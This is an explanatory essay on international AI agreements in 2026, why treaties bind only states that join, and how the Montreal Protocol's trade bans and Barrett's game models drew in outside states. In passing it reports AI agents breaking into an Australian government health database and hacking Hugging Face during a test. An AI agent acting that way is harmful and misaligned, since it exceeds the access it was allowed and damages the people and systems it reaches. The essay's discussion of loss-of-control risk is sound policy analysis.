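# International AI agreements and the states that stay outside them

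## Why an international agreement binds only the states that join

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) is a set of commitments that governments make to one another about how people and companies in their countries may build and use AI. Some agreements are political declarations with no legal force. Others are treaties, which international law obliges the consenting states (the parties, or members) to keep. The opt-in problem is that a treaty binds only the states that join it, but its aim may require every state capable of building dangerous AI to comply, because a dangerous system built in one country could harm all countries.

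Calls for a worldwide agreement grew during 2026. On 23 September, the UN Security Council held its first meeting about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI (Stanciuc, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, 2026). The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the meeting that no country can contain the risks of the most advanced systems by itself, naming catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control over the systems (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an agent (an AI program that carries out tasks on its own) built by the American company OpenAI had got into an Australian government health database, an example of harm across a border (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General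 Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). Two months later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026).

Others reject the premise. The heads of Meta and the chip company Nvidia want to press ahead with AI at full speed, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). The United States government also objects to the remedy. In September 2025 its delegate Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the Security Council that it rejected all attempts at "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance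 Reveals* traces this position to the AI Action Plan, in which the administration faulted international efforts for burdensome rules, values at odds with American ones and growing Chinese Communist Party influence. China does not oppose oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026).

Centralized control is a worry regardless of American interests, because an authority able to stop an AI project in any country would hold enormous power. Bengio's own list of threats includes concentration of power, so advocates of an agreement have to answer this worry too. Much of the disagreement depends on whether a single AI system could in fact do grave harm everywhere. If it could not, each country could regulate AI at home, and it would matter little which countries had signed an agreement.

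### The rule of consent

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* of 1969 sets out the basic law. Under Article 26, a treaty in force binds its parties, and they must perform it in good faith. Under Article 34, a treaty "does not create either obligations or rights" for an outside state without its consent. Article 35 adds that an obligation binds an outside state only if the parties intend it to and that state accepts it expressly in writing. For rights, silence is enough, because the law presumes that a state agrees to a benefit. Fifty states could therefore promise a fifty-first access to their AI services without asking it first. They could not forbid it to train an AI model, and if they banned such training among themselves, it could lawfully continue.

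A government usually consents to a treaty in two steps. It signs, and later ratifies, often after a vote in its parliament. Between signing and ratifying, it must only refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, and that duty ends once it makes clear that it will not join. The treaty must then take effect. If its text sets no condition for this, Article 24 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires the consent of every state that negotiated it, which would let any one of them delay the treaty for the rest. Drafters commonly avoid this with an entry-into-force threshold, the number or weight of ratifications needed for the treaty to take effect.

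The United States has never joined the Vienna Convention. ASIL's *Benchbook on International Law* (2014) quotes the State Department's explanation that the government signed on 24 April 1970 and the Senate has not given its consent, but the United States regards many of the provisions as customary international law. Customary law develops from what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it, and Article 38 of the convention allows for a treaty's rule to bind outside states as custom. But custom requires wide and consistent practice, which normally takes years to develop, and a state that objects from the start can usually stay exempt. Custom therefore seems poorly suited to governing AI, because the leading systems change within months.

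Members also cannot force a state to sign. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if a state's consent came from a threat or use of force that violates the UN Charter. The article covers only force, so its wording does not include a threat to stop buying a country's exports.

### The Security Council's exception, and the veto

The United Nations Security Council can bind states that have joined no treaty on the subject, because UN members agree under Article 25 of the UN Charter to carry out its decisions. The Council first determines that a threat to the peace exists (Article 39). It may then require measures short of force, including breaking off economic relations and interrupting "means of communication" (Article 41). If it considers such measures inadequate, it may use air, sea or land forces (Article 42). This power also rests on consent,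 since states accepted the Charter when they joined the UN. But nearly every state has joined, and members may not choose which decisions to carry out.

The Council has used this power to lay down general rules. In 2004 it adopted Resolution 1540, which requires all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state actors such as terrorist groups. According to the United Nations' *Frequently Asked Questions on Resolution 1540 (2004)*, this duty applies regardless of which weapons treaties a state has joined. The resolution is the nearest precedent for an AI rule that no state could opt out of, but it is limited because it targets private groups rather than governments' own programmes, and the committee that oversees it neither investigates nor prosecutes violations. It was also contentious and took seven months to negotiate. According to SIPRI's *Appendix 11A. United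 Nations Security*, most delegations in the debate before the vote agreed that the substance mattered, but most also had reservations about the Council "legislating" for every other member.

For AI, the larger obstacle is the vote. A decision of this kind needs the support of nine of the Council's fifteen members, and China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto it by voting against it. An abstention by one of the five does not block a decision, according to the United Nations' *voting system* page. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on enforcement. The United States and China, the two leading states in AI, could therefore each veto a measure aimed at themselves or at a friend. The Council could in principle still bind a third country that both wanted to restrain. At the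 September 2026 meeting, Kratsios warned that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as the Center on International Cooperation reported, which makes a binding resolution unlikely for now.

### Free riders and dangerous outsiders

How much an outside state matters depends on what the agreement is for. A country that keeps burning coal while others cut their greenhouse gas emissions is a free rider, because it benefits from the milder climate without paying for it. That is unfair, and it tempts others to do the same. Economists study this temptation with the participation game, a model of who joins when staying out is cheaper. But the members' cuts still reduce total emissions. If members produce 80 percent of the world's emissions and halve them, the total falls by 40 percent even if the outside states change nothing, so long as dirty industry does not move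 to them.

Suppose an agreement forbids training AI models above a certain level of capability because nobody yet knows how to control them. Ten states could build such a model. Nine comply, and the tenth trains one. If the fear behind the ban is right, the nine states' restraint has achieved some delay and perhaps nothing else. The tenth state is a dangerous outsider, meaning one whose own activity can defeat the agreement's purpose.

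The MIRI Technical Governance Team, a research group that has proposed an international halt to the development of superintelligence (AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks), gives several reasons why this second situation is so hard to manage. First, cautious states join and slow down while reckless ones carry on, so a partial agreement can leave the most dangerous work to the least careful states. If only the leading country stops, the runner-up catches up and keeps going. Second, a member that doubts whether anyone can stop an outsider may leave the agreement and start racing too, so a single outside project can make the agreement collapse. Third, members have to monitor even harmless outside states, and this burden is heaviest early on, when there are few members to share it and many outsiders to watch.

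The team is an advocate, and its case draws much of its strength from the belief that superintelligence built with present methods would lead to human extinction. The distinction holds without that belief, because a model that could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon would also need to exist only once to endanger other countries. By contrast, few if any states would endanger others by staying outside agreements on labelling AI-generated pictures or on hiring software, since one country's lax rules do most of their damage at home.

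A country with no large computing facilities that stays out of a halt is at most a free rider. It becomes dangerous if a company moves its laboratory there to escape the rules, or if better methods reduce the computing power that a forbidden model needs.

### Never joining, leaving and cheating

A state can fail to comply with an agreement in three ways, which treaty law treats differently. One is never joining it. A state that never joined has broken no promise, so other states cannot accuse it of a breach, though they may dislike what it does and refuse to trade with it.

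A state that withdraws from a treaty is bound by it only until the withdrawal takes effect. Article 54 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* allows a state to withdraw under the treaty's own terms or with the consent of all parties. If the treaty does not mention withdrawal, a state generally has no right to leave unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and then the state must give at least twelve months' notice. For AI agreements, the practical worry is that a departing state keeps its computing equipment and whatever it learned or received as a member.

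A state that cheats remains a party to the treaty but breaks its rules, and the other parties have a legal remedy. After a material breach (a violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose), they may by unanimous agreement suspend or end the treaty, either with the cheating state alone or among all of them. A single party may suspend it for itself if the breach "radically changes the position of every party". A ban on dangerous AI would seem to fit that description. However, this remedy allows more states to stop complying, which would undermine the ban, so a treaty on AI would need penalties of its own. Cheating is also harder to see than refusal to join, which is public, or lawful withdrawal, which comes with notice. It is done in secret, and members have to find it by verification, the means by which parties check on one another.

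### How advanced AI is made

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine what it produces from a given input. The developer sets the weights through training, starting with random values. Software gives the model a piece of text, compares its prediction of what comes next with the real continuation, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this across trillions of fragments of text. In later rounds, the model attempts tasks such as programming, and the software adjusts the weights to make successful approaches more likely.

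The arithmetic explains why this takes industrial equipment. Developers count training in FLOP, single arithmetic operations by a computer, and a common rule of thumb for the first stage is

FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of text fragments.

Training a model with one trillion weights on twenty trillion fragments of data takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. One specialised AI chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would need about 9,500 years to do this, and 35,000 of them working together would need about a hundred days. Such chips sit in data centres, buildings that can draw as much electricity as a town.

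Each ingredient of an outside state's AI programme gives other states a way to interfere with it. The state has to obtain chips, and a few companies in a few countries dominate their supply. It also has to keep replacing them because, as the MIRI Technical Governance Team points out, chips wear out and become obsolete. It has to house and power the chips, which is hard to hide. If it instead rents computing power from a data centre abroad, the owner can refuse or cut off access.

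A trained model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Once someone has stolen or published the weights, nobody can take them back. Running the model still takes chips, though far fewer than training it did. Relatively few people can advance the most capable systems, and the MIRI team worries that even a few who move to an outside state could take much of the expertise with them. Their methods also spread through papers and conversation, and each improvement reduces the number of chips the next project needs.

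### The levers

States that want an outsider to join, or at least to stop the activity that the agreement restricts, can apply several kinds of pressure. They can reward membership, for example with access to shared computing power or safe AI services. They can restrict trade with an outside state in the goods and services the agreement covers, for example by refusing to buy AI services developed there. They can deny the outsider chips, rented computing power, model weights and experts. They can cut its internet connections, so that it cannot reach computers abroad or sell what it has built. They can also impose sanctions outside AI, on banking, travel or trade in unrelated goods. The most extreme option is force, from covert sabotage of a data centre to open attack, but the UN Charter's general ban on the threat or use of force applies to members and outside states alike.

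## AI agreements in 2026 and who stayed out of them

By December 2026, governments had made several international agreements on AI, but none limited how capable a system a country could build. One is a human-rights treaty that has not yet taken effect. Another set up an organisation in Shanghai that aims to spread AI technology and skills to developing countries. Two are political declarations about frontier models, the most advanced AI models. The United Nations also has a scientific panel and a regular forum on AI. The United States has signed but not ratified the treaty, China leads the Shanghai organisation, and neither country backed the declarations.

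### The Council of Europe's convention

The first treaty with binding rules on AI is a framework convention on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe (2024), a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened it for signature on 5 September 2024. A party must ensure that its public authorities use AI in ways consistent with human rights and democracy. It must have procedures for assessing risks and provide remedies for people whose rights an AI system has violated. It must also address the risks from private companies, but can choose how. Norway has declared that it will apply the treaty's principles to companies directly, while Ukraine has promised "other appropriate measures".

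The exemptions matter more for dangerous AI. The treaty does not cover national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security. It also exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. An army or company that trained a dangerous model and kept it in the laboratory would therefore be mostly exempt, even in a country that had joined.

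The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe, have ratified it. By late October 2026, twenty states and the European Union had signed, but only the Union had ratified, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The Union ratified on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026). It counts towards the five but is not a member state, so the convention needed four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states. Even if all four had arrived the day after that count, the convention could not take effect before 1 February 2027.

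The United States signed the treaty on the first day, under President Biden, but has not ratified it. China could not have signed, because signature is open only to the Council's members, the European Union and the outside countries that helped draft the text. Once the treaty is in force, the Council may invite other states to join, but only if every party agrees, so a single party could keep China out. That rule may suit a treaty among states that share democratic values, but it would defeat a treaty that needed every capable state to comply.

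Parties to the treaty mostly monitor their own compliance. Each appoints an independent domestic body to oversee it, and reports to a conference of the parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. The treaty provides for no international inspectors or penalties, and a party can leave with three months' notice. States that stay out face no penalty either, and the treaty encourages parties to help them follow its rules and to include them in exchanges of information.

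### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. No country had formally announced membership until the signing ceremony a year later, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 states, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam followed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November WAICO had 38 founding members, and China became the first to ratify the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The organisation was then still preparing to operate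 fully.

Any state can join WAICO, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) by SESEC, a European office that follows technical standards in China. A Council makes decisions and can admit outside states as observers, and a Secretariat carries out the decisions. The first 37 members cover nearly half the world's territory and population, according to a Chinese estimate that SESEC cites, but most have limited technological capabilities. They do not include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, India or any member of the European Union.

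WAICO has three priorities: training people and widening access to AI, matching countries that need AI technology with suppliers, and supporting the UN's work. None of these restricts what a member may build, so there is little to verify. An outside state forgoes the training and the contracts, whose value nobody can judge yet. Its companies could also later find it harder to sell in member countries if those countries adopt Chinese-led standards and the companies build to different ones. SESEC leaves open whether members will adopt those standards in practice.

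### Two declarations on frontier models

On 21 September 2026, Norway's prime minister and Finland's president launched a declaration that AI must remain under human control. The text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), carried 22 signatures from twenty countries and the European Commission, since Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The initial signatories included Germany, Canada, Spain, Australia, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan or India. The declaration stayed open for others, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later.

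The signatories want AI companies to accept mandatory testing before they release a model, with independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. Most ambitiously, they ask UN members to explore a new international institution that would set standards, make verification possible and convene states when AI passes certain capability thresholds. Such an institution could be the start of a treaty regime, but the signatories have so far promised only to call for it, and a leader who endorses the declaration takes on no legal duty.

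The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, without deadlines or common limits on risk. Including companies lets an American laboratory make a promise that its government refuses to make, but a company can drop a voluntary promise more easily than a state can leave a treaty.

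### The United Nations' panel and forum

The UN General Assembly set up two AI bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty experts who assess the evidence on AI's risks and benefits. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where governments discuss policy. Every UN member can take part in the Dialogue, so no member is formally outside it. But neither body can bind a state or inspect a laboratory.

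The panel can still influence what governments believe. In September 2026 it warned that current safeguards were "unravelling", after AI agents in an OpenAI test had hacked the AI model host Hugging Face that summer. Anthony Aguirre (2026) reported the warning in *Statement* for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI.

On 23 November, a UN special summit on AI safety met in Bridgetown, Barbados. The Finnish transport ministry said the summit's main message was that AI development should be human-centric and well governed, and that countries should share its benefits more evenly. Finland's minister Lulu Ranne said the summit had heeded the Norwegian-Finnish declaration, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. The same day, Guterres asked governments for a framework with independent oversight within a year. His proposal goes further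 than anything the UN has now, but he cannot require governments to adopt it.

| Agreement | Who joined | Notable absentees | What joining requires | How members check compliance | Cost of staying out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention (2024, not in force) | 20 states and the EU signed; only the EU had ratified by late October 2026 | China; the United States signed but has not ratified | Laws that keep AI use consistent with human rights, with exemptions for defence, national security and most research | National oversight bodies and periodic reports | None |
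| WAICO (July 2026) | 38 founding members, including China, Russia and Brazil | United States, EU members, United Kingdom, Japan, India | Signing and ratifying the founding agreement; no limits on AI among its priorities | Little to check | Loss of training, technology and contracts |
| Norwegian-Finnish declaration (September 2026) | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | United States, China | A leader's endorsement | No checks | None |
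| Paris Call (November 2026) | Six countries and ten companies | United States, China, Google, Meta | A voluntary promise on testing and incident alerts | Outside testing "where appropriate" | None |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue (2025) | Open to all UN members | None formally | UN membership | No rules to check | None |

Some states belong to more than one group. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa joined WAICO and also endorsed the Norwegian-Finnish declaration, while Georgia signed both the Council of Europe's convention and the WAICO agreement. Belonging to several groups is easy while membership requires so little, but it would become harder if one group began to restrict trade in AI with countries outside it.

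### What Washington and Beijing say

The American government objects to international control of AI in general. In September 2026, a year after Kratsios rejected "global governance" of AI at the Security Council, President Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any international scheme to govern the technology, according to Aguirre. In early October he also turned down calls to work with China on AI safety, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported. His summit with President Xi Jinping had made progress, the newspaper noted, but evidently not enough to change his mind. The two countries had reached a narrow understanding in November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

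Trump has chosen voluntary commitments at home instead. The leaders of six large American technology companies signed an accord with him in the autumn. On 3 December the White House said that the six had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). So the administration accepts that somebody should check the companies' work, but not that foreigners should have a say in how. An audit for the American government gives other countries little assurance unless they can see the results.

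Beijing presents international AI governance mainly as a question of fair access. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO's aim as the orderly development of AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". State broadcaster CGTN (2026) called the organisation a response to developing countries that want to close the digital divide. On 9 November, the day of the Paris Call, ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China hoped more countries would join and that WAICO would concentrate on practical cooperation with the Global South (Cao and Sun, 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*).

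SESEC traces these ideas to China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, which combined respect for national sovereignty with the goal of making AI a global public good under the UN. The emphasis on sovereignty would be hard to reconcile with allowing foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres. China also risks little by endorsing UN oversight while American opposition makes strict oversight unlikely, so its statements are weak evidence of what it would accept in a negotiation.

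### Leicht's argument that the incentives are missing

Before the agreements of 2026, the policy analyst Anton Leicht predicted much of this in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*. Leicht thinks no treaty design could satisfy every government, because no leading AI power has an incentive to offer terms the others could accept. Many researchers instead treat an AI treaty as a coordination problem that a sufficiently clever design could solve.

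He starts with the United States, which any serious agreement needs because it builds most frontier models and controls much of the chip supply. In his view, it wants almost nothing from other countries on AI. If Americans wanted stricter rules, Congress or the states could pass them, and the country has no AI standard it wants others to adopt. The United States would like concessions on manufacturing or military bases, but a treaty on AI safety is an odd way to get them. China cannot lead in its place, because the United States would not join a Chinese project and would distrust countries that did, and those countries depend on American chips and models.

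Verification makes an agreement harder to reach, since both powers would have to expose closely guarded models and training methods to outsiders. Leicht also doubts that other states can help, because he thinks they know less about AI than the two powers they want to restrain and have no leverage over them. The powers might see a proposal from these states as an attempt to catch up.

His other main reason is timing. Governments disagree about how important AI is, and their views change as the technology advances. An agreement officials reach on deepfakes and copyright can collapse once their leaders start to see AI as a matter of military power. Leicht points to the EU's AI Act, which began as technical consumer regulation and nearly failed when AI became a prominent political issue midway through.

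The events of 2026 fit Leicht's description of the United States well, but fit his view of other countries less well. Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and South Africa joined WAICO, a Chinese-led organisation, despite the risk of American displeasure, though this required little of them because WAICO restricts nothing. Twenty governments also put the control of frontier models on the UN's agenda, which suggests that they care more than Leicht expected, although they gained no leverage by doing so.

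Leicht's claim that the United States needs little from others also has a gap, because the country can regulate the dangers of American models by itself but cannot stop a dangerous model in China. If American officials came to fear such a model as a hazard, and not only as a competitor's success, they would want something that only Beijing could provide, and Beijing would want the same from them. So far Washington has tried to slow China down by restricting its access to chips, which requires no bargain. Whether Leicht is right about the long run therefore depends on what the two governments come to fear, which by his own account can change quickly.

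Leicht expects useful agreements to come only after a shock, and to be narrow. His models are the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which halted a race in warships once Britain could no longer afford it, and the 2015 deal that restricted Iran's nuclear programme. He recommends that experts prepare simple proposals now for leaders to use in a crisis. His view had a mild test in the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke into real systems. By late September there had been a declaration and a Security Council meeting but no binding rule, perhaps because the harm was too small. A larger shock might lead to more, but his approach depends on the first disaster leaving time to negotiate, which people who fear losing control of AI altogether doubt.

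### Whether shallow agreements deepen

Defenders of modest agreements answer that a weak text can develop into a strong one as states get used to meeting, build up a staff and a shared body of evidence, and later add obligations. The best-known example is the 1985 convention on the ozone layer, which set no limits but led to a protocol in 1987 that did. Leicht partly agrees, noting that many temporary treaties have prepared the ground for broader institutions.

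The Council of Europe's convention leaves room for such growth. Its preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues, and the parties are to consider additions and amendments when they meet. But an amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it, so any one party can delay or block it. A separate supplementary treaty would avoid that veto but would bind only the states that chose to join it, which brings back the opt-in problem. The slow pace is also a problem, since the convention took twenty months to get its first ratification and frontier models changed several times in that period.

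AI summits are a more discouraging precedent. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI at Bletchley Park in England. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the final statement. Leicht argues that this happened because more governments began to care about AI and stopped following Britain's focus on safety. An agreement that everyone can sign because it requires nothing may lose members once its subject becomes important.

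Deeper cooperation looks more plausible among the countries behind the Norwegian-Finnish declaration. Norway will make the safety of frontier AI its main priority when it chairs digital cooperation among the Nordic and Baltic states in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). These governments could agree on common tests and share incident reports without waiting for other states. But each further obligation would give the United States and China another reason to stay out, unless staying out began to put them at a disadvantage.

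## The ozone treaty: trade restrictions that brought outsiders in

A state that stays out of today's AI agreements gives up little or nothing. States outside the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, stood to lose more, because its members agreed to stop trading with them in the chemicals it controlled. Every UN member state eventually joined.

The ozone layer, 15 to 25 miles up, shields the ground from ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and air conditioners, rise slowly to that height and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. CFCs can last a century or more, according to *Europeans OK Pact to Limit Ozone-Destroying Chemicals* (Los Angeles Times, December 1988). One country's cuts therefore protect everyone, which tempts other countries to free-ride. A state outside the treaty could also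 undo part of the members' work through what economists call leakage, if CFC factories moved there and sold their output back to members.

### What outside states lost

The trade rules are in *Article 4* of the treaty. The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, publishes both the original 1987 text and the amended one. Each member had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from outside states within a year of the treaty taking effect. Members also had to list products that contained the chemicals and ban imports of those products from outside states. They had to discourage exports of CFC technology to outside states and stop subsidising or insuring exports of equipment for making CFCs to them. The 1987 text banned only developing-country members from exporting the chemicals themselves to outside states, starting in 1993. The amended text extends that ban to every member.

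The drafters also considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, reports that experts judged this unworkable and that members never adopted it. An AI agreement would face the same difficulty, since a customs officer cannot tell by inspecting a drug or an engine whether a forbidden AI model helped design it.

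An outside state could escape the trade bans without joining if a meeting of the members found that it fully complied with the treaty's limits and it had supplied the data to show this. The bans therefore penalised states for their conduct rather than for refusing to sign. A similar clause in an AI agreement could suit a government that objects to global governance of AI but would accept the limits, provided it let others check its compliance.

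Under the amended article, a member that has not accepted the controls on a particular chemical also counts as an outside state for that chemical, and the other members must stop trading it with that state. Members could therefore add chemicals without waiting for everyone and still put pressure on those that had not accepted the new controls. By December 2014, every party had ratified all the amendments then in existence, according to UNEP's *Montreal Protocol Celebrates Landmark Achievement with Universal Ratification of All Amendments* (2014).

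### The threshold, the grace period and the fund

The treaty could take effect only after at least 11 countries, representing two-thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it. The consumption requirement mattered more, because without it a group of small users could have started the treaty alone, and their trade bans would have hurt nobody.

The treaty gave developing countries easier terms. A developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person could delay its cuts by ten years, according to ECOLEX's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*. It still had to reach the same limits as rich countries eventually. A 1990 amendment added a fund through which rich countries pay developing countries' compliance costs. Rich countries had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007, Barrett reports. *Who will win the ozone game?*, a game-theoretic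 analysis, argues that the ten-year delay made the treaty less stable and that developing countries could have bargained for larger payments.

Membership grew quickly. The Ozone Secretariat's *Status of ratification, accession, acceptance or approval of the agreements* (2009) gives each party's date, and counting from it shows the pace:

| Date | Parties |
|---|---|
| 1 January 1989 (treaty takes effect) | 30 |
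| End of 1989 | 52 |
| End of 1991 | 73 |
| End of 1993 | 130 |
| 16 September 2009 | 196 |

When Timor-Leste ratified in September 2009, the protocol and the 1985 ozone convention became the first UN treaties that every state had ratified, according to the secretariat's page *Treaties and Decisions*. Yearly production of the controlled chemicals fell from over 1.8 million tonnes in 1987 to about 45,000 tonnes in 2010, UNEP reports.

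The dates do not show whether the bans or the money did more to bring states in. Fifty-seven parties joined in 1992 and 1993, around the time the general export ban began, which suggests that the bans worked. But the 1990 amendment also took effect in August 1992, and some of the 57 were newly independent states joining many treaties at once. China (June 1991) and India (June 1992) each accepted the protocol and the 1990 amendment on the same day, so the fund was probably a large part of why they joined.

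### Barrett's theory of self-enforcing agreements

Scott Barrett, an economist at Columbia University, has studied since the early 1990s why some treaties attract members and others do not. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) starts from the fact that no outside authority can enforce an environmental treaty, so the treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member does better by staying in than by leaving. Barrett's models implied that such agreements could achieve little. Barrett (1998) added that the main obstacle is deterring free riders rather than getting members to keep their promises.

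The Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of 1997, shows why the two are connected, since a treaty can hardly punish members for cheating if they can leave without penalty. A member that missed its target for 2008–2012 was supposed to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus 30 percent. But as Barrett explained in Policy Exchange's *Negotiating the next climate change treaty* (2009), the member could avoid this by refusing to join the next period unless it got a generous new limit. The United States never ratified Kyoto and faced no penalty for staying out.

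Suppose that ten equal states are playing the participation game, in which each decides whether to join a treaty. A state that joins lowers its own payoff by 3 but gives every state, including itself and any non-members, a benefit of 1. If all ten join, each gets 10 − 3 = 7, and if none join, each gets 0. But whatever the others do, a state that joins ends up 3 − 1 = 2 worse off than if it had stayed out, so no state joins.

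An entry-into-force threshold helps a little. If the treaty takes effect only once four states join, each of the four gets 4 − 3 = 1. None of them leaves, because the treaty would then fail and the state that left would get nothing. But a fifth state would get 2 by joining and already gets 4 by staying out. The treaty therefore remains at four members, and the six free riders each get 4 while the members each get 1.

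If members also ban trade with outside states, each member loses 0.5 for every outside state, and each outside state loses 0.5 for every member.

| Other states already in | Joining, no bans | Staying out, no bans | Joining, with bans | Staying out, with bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 | −6.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 7 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 9 | 7 | 9 | 7 | 4.5 |

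A state does slightly better outside the treaty when six others have joined, but better inside once seven have, and its advantage from joining grows with each new member. Past this tipping point everyone joins. No outside states are then left to ban trade with, so the members get their 7 without losing any trade.

Below the tipping point, the bans make things worse, because a lone member would cut itself off from nine trading partners. A threshold of eight members works because a state that ratifies early has no obligations until seven others have ratified, so it risks nothing. Once eight states have joined, no member gains by leaving, and both remaining states gain by joining.

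Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, give a general formula for the tipping point when outside states retaliate with barriers of their own:

tipping point = (N − 1)/2 + G/(2L)

Here N is the number of states, G is what a state gains by free riding, and L is what it loses for each partner it stops trading with. In the example, the tipping point is 4.5 + 2/(2 × 0.5) = 6.5 other states. The tipping point is always more than half of the other states, so a state that has no idea what the rest will do is safer staying out. A threshold gives it some of the assurance it needs to join.

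An experiment also tested this on students at two German universities, who played for money in groups of five. In one version, a single player could impose the link between trade and cooperation on the whole group. When the gains from trade were small, all 20 groups tried the link and fewer than half succeeded. In another version, the link took effect only if four of the five voted for it, and those who did then had to cooperate. Three-quarters of the groups tried it and succeeded. Students playing for a few euros are a weak guide to how governments behave, but the result supports the case for a threshold over letting each state start penalising others on its own.

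### A prize for staying out

Now suppose one of the ten states would get a private prize from the forbidden activity, a gain it keeps for itself. If all nine others join, joining is still worth 7 to it, and staying out is worth 4.5 plus the prize, so any prize above 2.5 keeps it out. Its gain from free riding is then more than 4.5, which puts its tipping point above nine, the number of other states.

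Trade restrictions may be less effective at bringing countries into an AI agreement. A country that kept making CFCs could at best supply a shrinking market, whereas a government that expects advanced AI to give it a military lead, or much faster growth than its rivals, may value that more than all the trade it stands to lose.

Members could respond with harsher bans. To outweigh a prize of 7, each of the nine bans would have to lower the outside state's payoff by more than 1, over twice as much as before. But severe bans usually also hurt the countries that impose them, and Barrett (2008) warns that harsher punishments tend to be less credible. The members could instead reduce the prize, for example by sharing the benefits of safe AI, so that a state gains less by building its own.

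How much a government expects to gain from building an AI system also depends on whether it thinks it can control the system. A government that expected to lose control would see nothing to gain, and might stop without a trade ban. Much of the argument over an AI treaty is therefore about the technology, and trade policy cannot settle that argument.

A second difference from ozone is that a single outsider might remove the treaty's whole benefit for the other nine states. In the example, they still get 9 − 3 − 0.5 = 5.5 each, because their own cuts do some good even if the tenth state makes none. If one dangerous outsider could defeat the treaty's purpose, each of the nine would lose 3 through its restraint and 0.5 in trade and get nothing in return. They would do better to give up the treaty together.

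### How much credit the trade bans deserve

Barrett calls the trade restriction the main incentive for countries to join the ozone treaty and comply with it. By his account, the threat was enough, so members never had to impose the restriction. The threat was believable because restricting trade with outside states also protected members' industries from leakage.

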